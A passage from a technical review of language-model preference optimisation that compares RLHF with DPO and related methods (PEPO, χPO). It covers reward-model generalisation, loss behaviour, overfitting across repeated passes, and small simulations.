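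One test in this group left both classes unrestricted and multiplied the true reward by 0.4, 1 or 4. As the scale increased, RLHF gained a clear advantage over online DPO. Both methods had the same information about the reward, so the difference has to come from their losses. Suppose the true gap between two responses is 5 and the policy's implicit gap is 3. The regression loss uses the error of 2 directly. The logistic loss compares preference probabilities of 99.3% and 95.3%, so its gradient is proportional to an error of only 0.04. The logistic function's flattening at large gaps also makes those gaps hard to estimate from noisy labels, but here it slows optimisation even with perfect labels.

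The test with a restricted reward model is harder to interpret. That model was trained on the dataset's "safer" labels, while online DPO learned from the harmlessness model, which was also the judge. Unless the labels and the harmlessness model agree closely, RLHF would have been at a disadvantage even with a full-size reward model. The result is consistent with the theorem about inadequate reward classes, but it does not isolate the effect of capacity.

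### How implicit rewards generalise

Razin and colleagues kept the training comparisons fixed and changed the test responses. They trained both kinds of reward starting from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One training set was UltraFeedback, where GPT-4's scores determine which response counts as better. The other was RewardMATH, which pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones. For some of the chat tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish.

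| Training data | Test responses | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

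The standard deviations across seeds are at most 1.2 percentage points, so the choice of seed does not explain the large differences. With the same chat comparisons and starting models, the implicit reward was 10.6 points less accurate than the separate reward model on new responses from the same source. After training on maths, the implicit reward did little better than chance on a second maths benchmark, where the separate reward model was almost perfectly accurate.

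The effect was starker in a smaller test, where the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers expressing agreement, which counted as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the answers were reworded, the separate reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was only about 2% accurate. This is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit reward score the wrong paraphrase higher.

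To derive their token-level explanation, Razin and colleagues follow a single training step while keeping the network's internal representations fixed. Let $h$ be the representation of a prompt and response. A training step on the pair $(y^w,y^l)$ changes the separate model's reward for another response $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\,h_{y^w}-h_{y^l}\big\rangle .$$

Only the representations matter here. For an implicit reward and responses one token long, their formula reduces to a change proportional to

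$$\mathbb 1[\bar y=y^w]-\mathbb 1[\bar y=y^l]-\pi(y^w)+\pi(y^l).$$

When the two answers being compared are single tokens, training changes all other tokens equally. If raters prefer "yes" to "no", training on that label does not favor "sure" over "never". With longer answers, training can even disfavor a paraphrase of the preferred answer, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others that could plausibly appear in the same place, including those in the paraphrase.

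The one-token case also makes the reward and policy dimensions concrete. The separate reward model fits one weight per coordinate of the representation, while the implicit reward fits one per coordinate for every token in the vocabulary. With 2,000 coordinates and 50,000 tokens, that is 2,000 weights against 100 million, on top of the same network. In the experiments, however, Razin and colleagues trained the whole network. They also did not vary the number of comparisons, so the results do not show how the accuracy gap depends on $n$.

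They also tested two simpler explanations for the gap, and neither accounted for it. The first was that a separate reward model uses the representation of the complete response, whereas an implicit reward also depends on the representations of partial responses. The second was that an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability.

Shi and colleagues cite this experiment as large-scale support for their claim that DPO learns rewards less efficiently. The same-source chat result fits that claim, but the 72% to 62% result on maths and code is in the opposite direction. Razin and colleagues object that Shi and colleagues' theorem depends on an unusual model and an estimator designed for one particular reward. Their explanation predicts which test responses should cause trouble, and the paraphrase results support it. It does not explain why implicit rewards sometimes do better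 on a new subject, which they leave as an open question.

Separate reward models also produced larger reward gaps, relative to the spread of their rewards, in all six rows of the table. Razin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that small gaps slow policy-gradient training, so the choice of reward model could affect the second stage of RLHF even when accuracy is equal. They did not test this by training policies against these rewards.

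### Comparing trained policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares the two training routes more closely, using Pythia language models and human comparisons of summaries. The reward model starts from the same checkpoint as the DPO policy and learns from the same comparisons, but has one extra linear layer. The second stage trains the policy with the DPO loss instead of PPO, on newly generated summaries labelled by the reward model. Differences between the routes therefore cannot come from the choice of optimiser or from extra human labels.

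The paper reports evidence that none of three factors alone explains the advantage of two-stage training: a tighter constraint to the reference policy, easier optimisation on fresh responses, or a reward model's ability to learn from more varied data. It does not claim to rule out any of these completely. It finds the most support for the hypothesis that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Razin and colleagues do not refute this hypothesis, because their results concern the accuracy of a reward. They accept that a gap between judging and generating may still affect how well the trained policies perform.

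Older comparisons of PPO and DPO mostly varied the quality of the reward. Shi and colleagues summarise two from 2024. Xu, Fu and colleagues, in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found that two-stage RLHF did better than DPO on safety and programming tasks with a perfect reward signal. Ivison and colleagues found that two-stage RLHF could beat DPO on Tulu 2 models when the reward model was good. In the original DPO experiments, DPO could beat PPO. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2 Large and trained for only three passes.

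This history fits the theory of inadequate model classes, but it provides little evidence about small datasets. A perfect reward signal is equivalent to unlimited noiseless labels, which a developer with 1,000 comparisons does not have. Such a developer needs to know how good a reward model those comparisons can produce.

### Repeated training on the same comparisons

Barla and colleagues tested how DPO performs over repeated passes through the same data, as one might train with a small dataset. They trained models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and used Llama 3 70B to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped sharply. The win rate of PEPO, their ensemble method, levelled off instead once the ensemble was large enough.

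Stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons was lowest gave a worse model than the best one available. Higher held-out loss often went with a higher win rate. One likely reason is that the logistic loss heavily penalises overconfidence. If a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly and gives every pair an implicit reward gap of 7, its average loss is about 1.75, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every pair a gap of zero. Agarwal and colleagues' summarisation experiment, where log-ratio gaps grew much larger under DPO than under IPO, suggests that such overconfidence is common.

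A small dataset makes it harder to decide when to stop training. If a developer holds out 100 of 1,000 comparisons, a measured accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, and only 900 comparisons remain for training.

The drop in performance with larger ensembles, noted earlier, does not isolate the effect of $n$, because an ensemble of four trains each policy on half as many comparisons as an ensemble of two and is also more pessimistic.

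In the win rates given earlier, PEPO is about 5 points ahead of χPO on both Llama and Mistral. Each win rate has a standard error between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so the choice of prompts would not easily explain the lead. But all the training runs used a single seed, and the standard errors do not include variation between runs.

The DPO+SFT baseline may also be weaker than it could be. Barla and colleagues trained it to imitate both preferred and rejected responses, to approximate the data distribution, whereas Liu and colleagues' experiments imitated only preferred responses. χPO ran at $\beta=0.1$, although its best temperature depends on coverage. The comparison is useful evidence about these settings, in which a language model's preferences replaced those of human raters.

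Exact sampling from PEPO's combined policy became very slow as training continued, because the sampler rejected nearly every candidate. Evaluating one 8-billion-parameter model this way took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token approximation.

### Small problems with a known reward

Barla and colleagues also ran simulations in which the best response is known, so no judge is needed. In one, a single prompt has 20 possible responses. The best has an average reward of 2.9, and the others have an average of 1. They varied the number of comparisons and the size of the ensemble. PEPO found the best response with every ensemble size and all five seeds, and an ensemble of three learned fastest. The formula in their theorem gives an ensemble of 38 policies at $\delta=0.01$, which would be far more pessimistic than this problem requires.

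A second simulation, which varied coverage, used three responses with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1. The best response made up 93% of the data. When the reference policy matched the data, χPO and PEPO both did better than DPO. This agrees with the theory, because the data covered the best response well and the other two poorly.

Barla and colleagues then kept the same data distribution but used a reference policy that gives the best response only once in 4,000 tries. With enough comparisons, PEPO still found the best response. DPO could still overrate one of the two rare responses. χPO failed because its penalty treats a response that is rare under the reference policy as uncertain, however often raters have seen it.

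The χPO failure also depends on the temperature $\beta$, which was 0.001. With Huang and colleagues' penalty, even a perfectly fitted reward gap of 0.5 gives the best response a probability of only about 12% at that temperature. At $\beta=0.0001$, the same calculation gives a probability close to 100%. A lower temperature would therefore let χPO choose the best response here, but it would weaken the protection against overrated responses.
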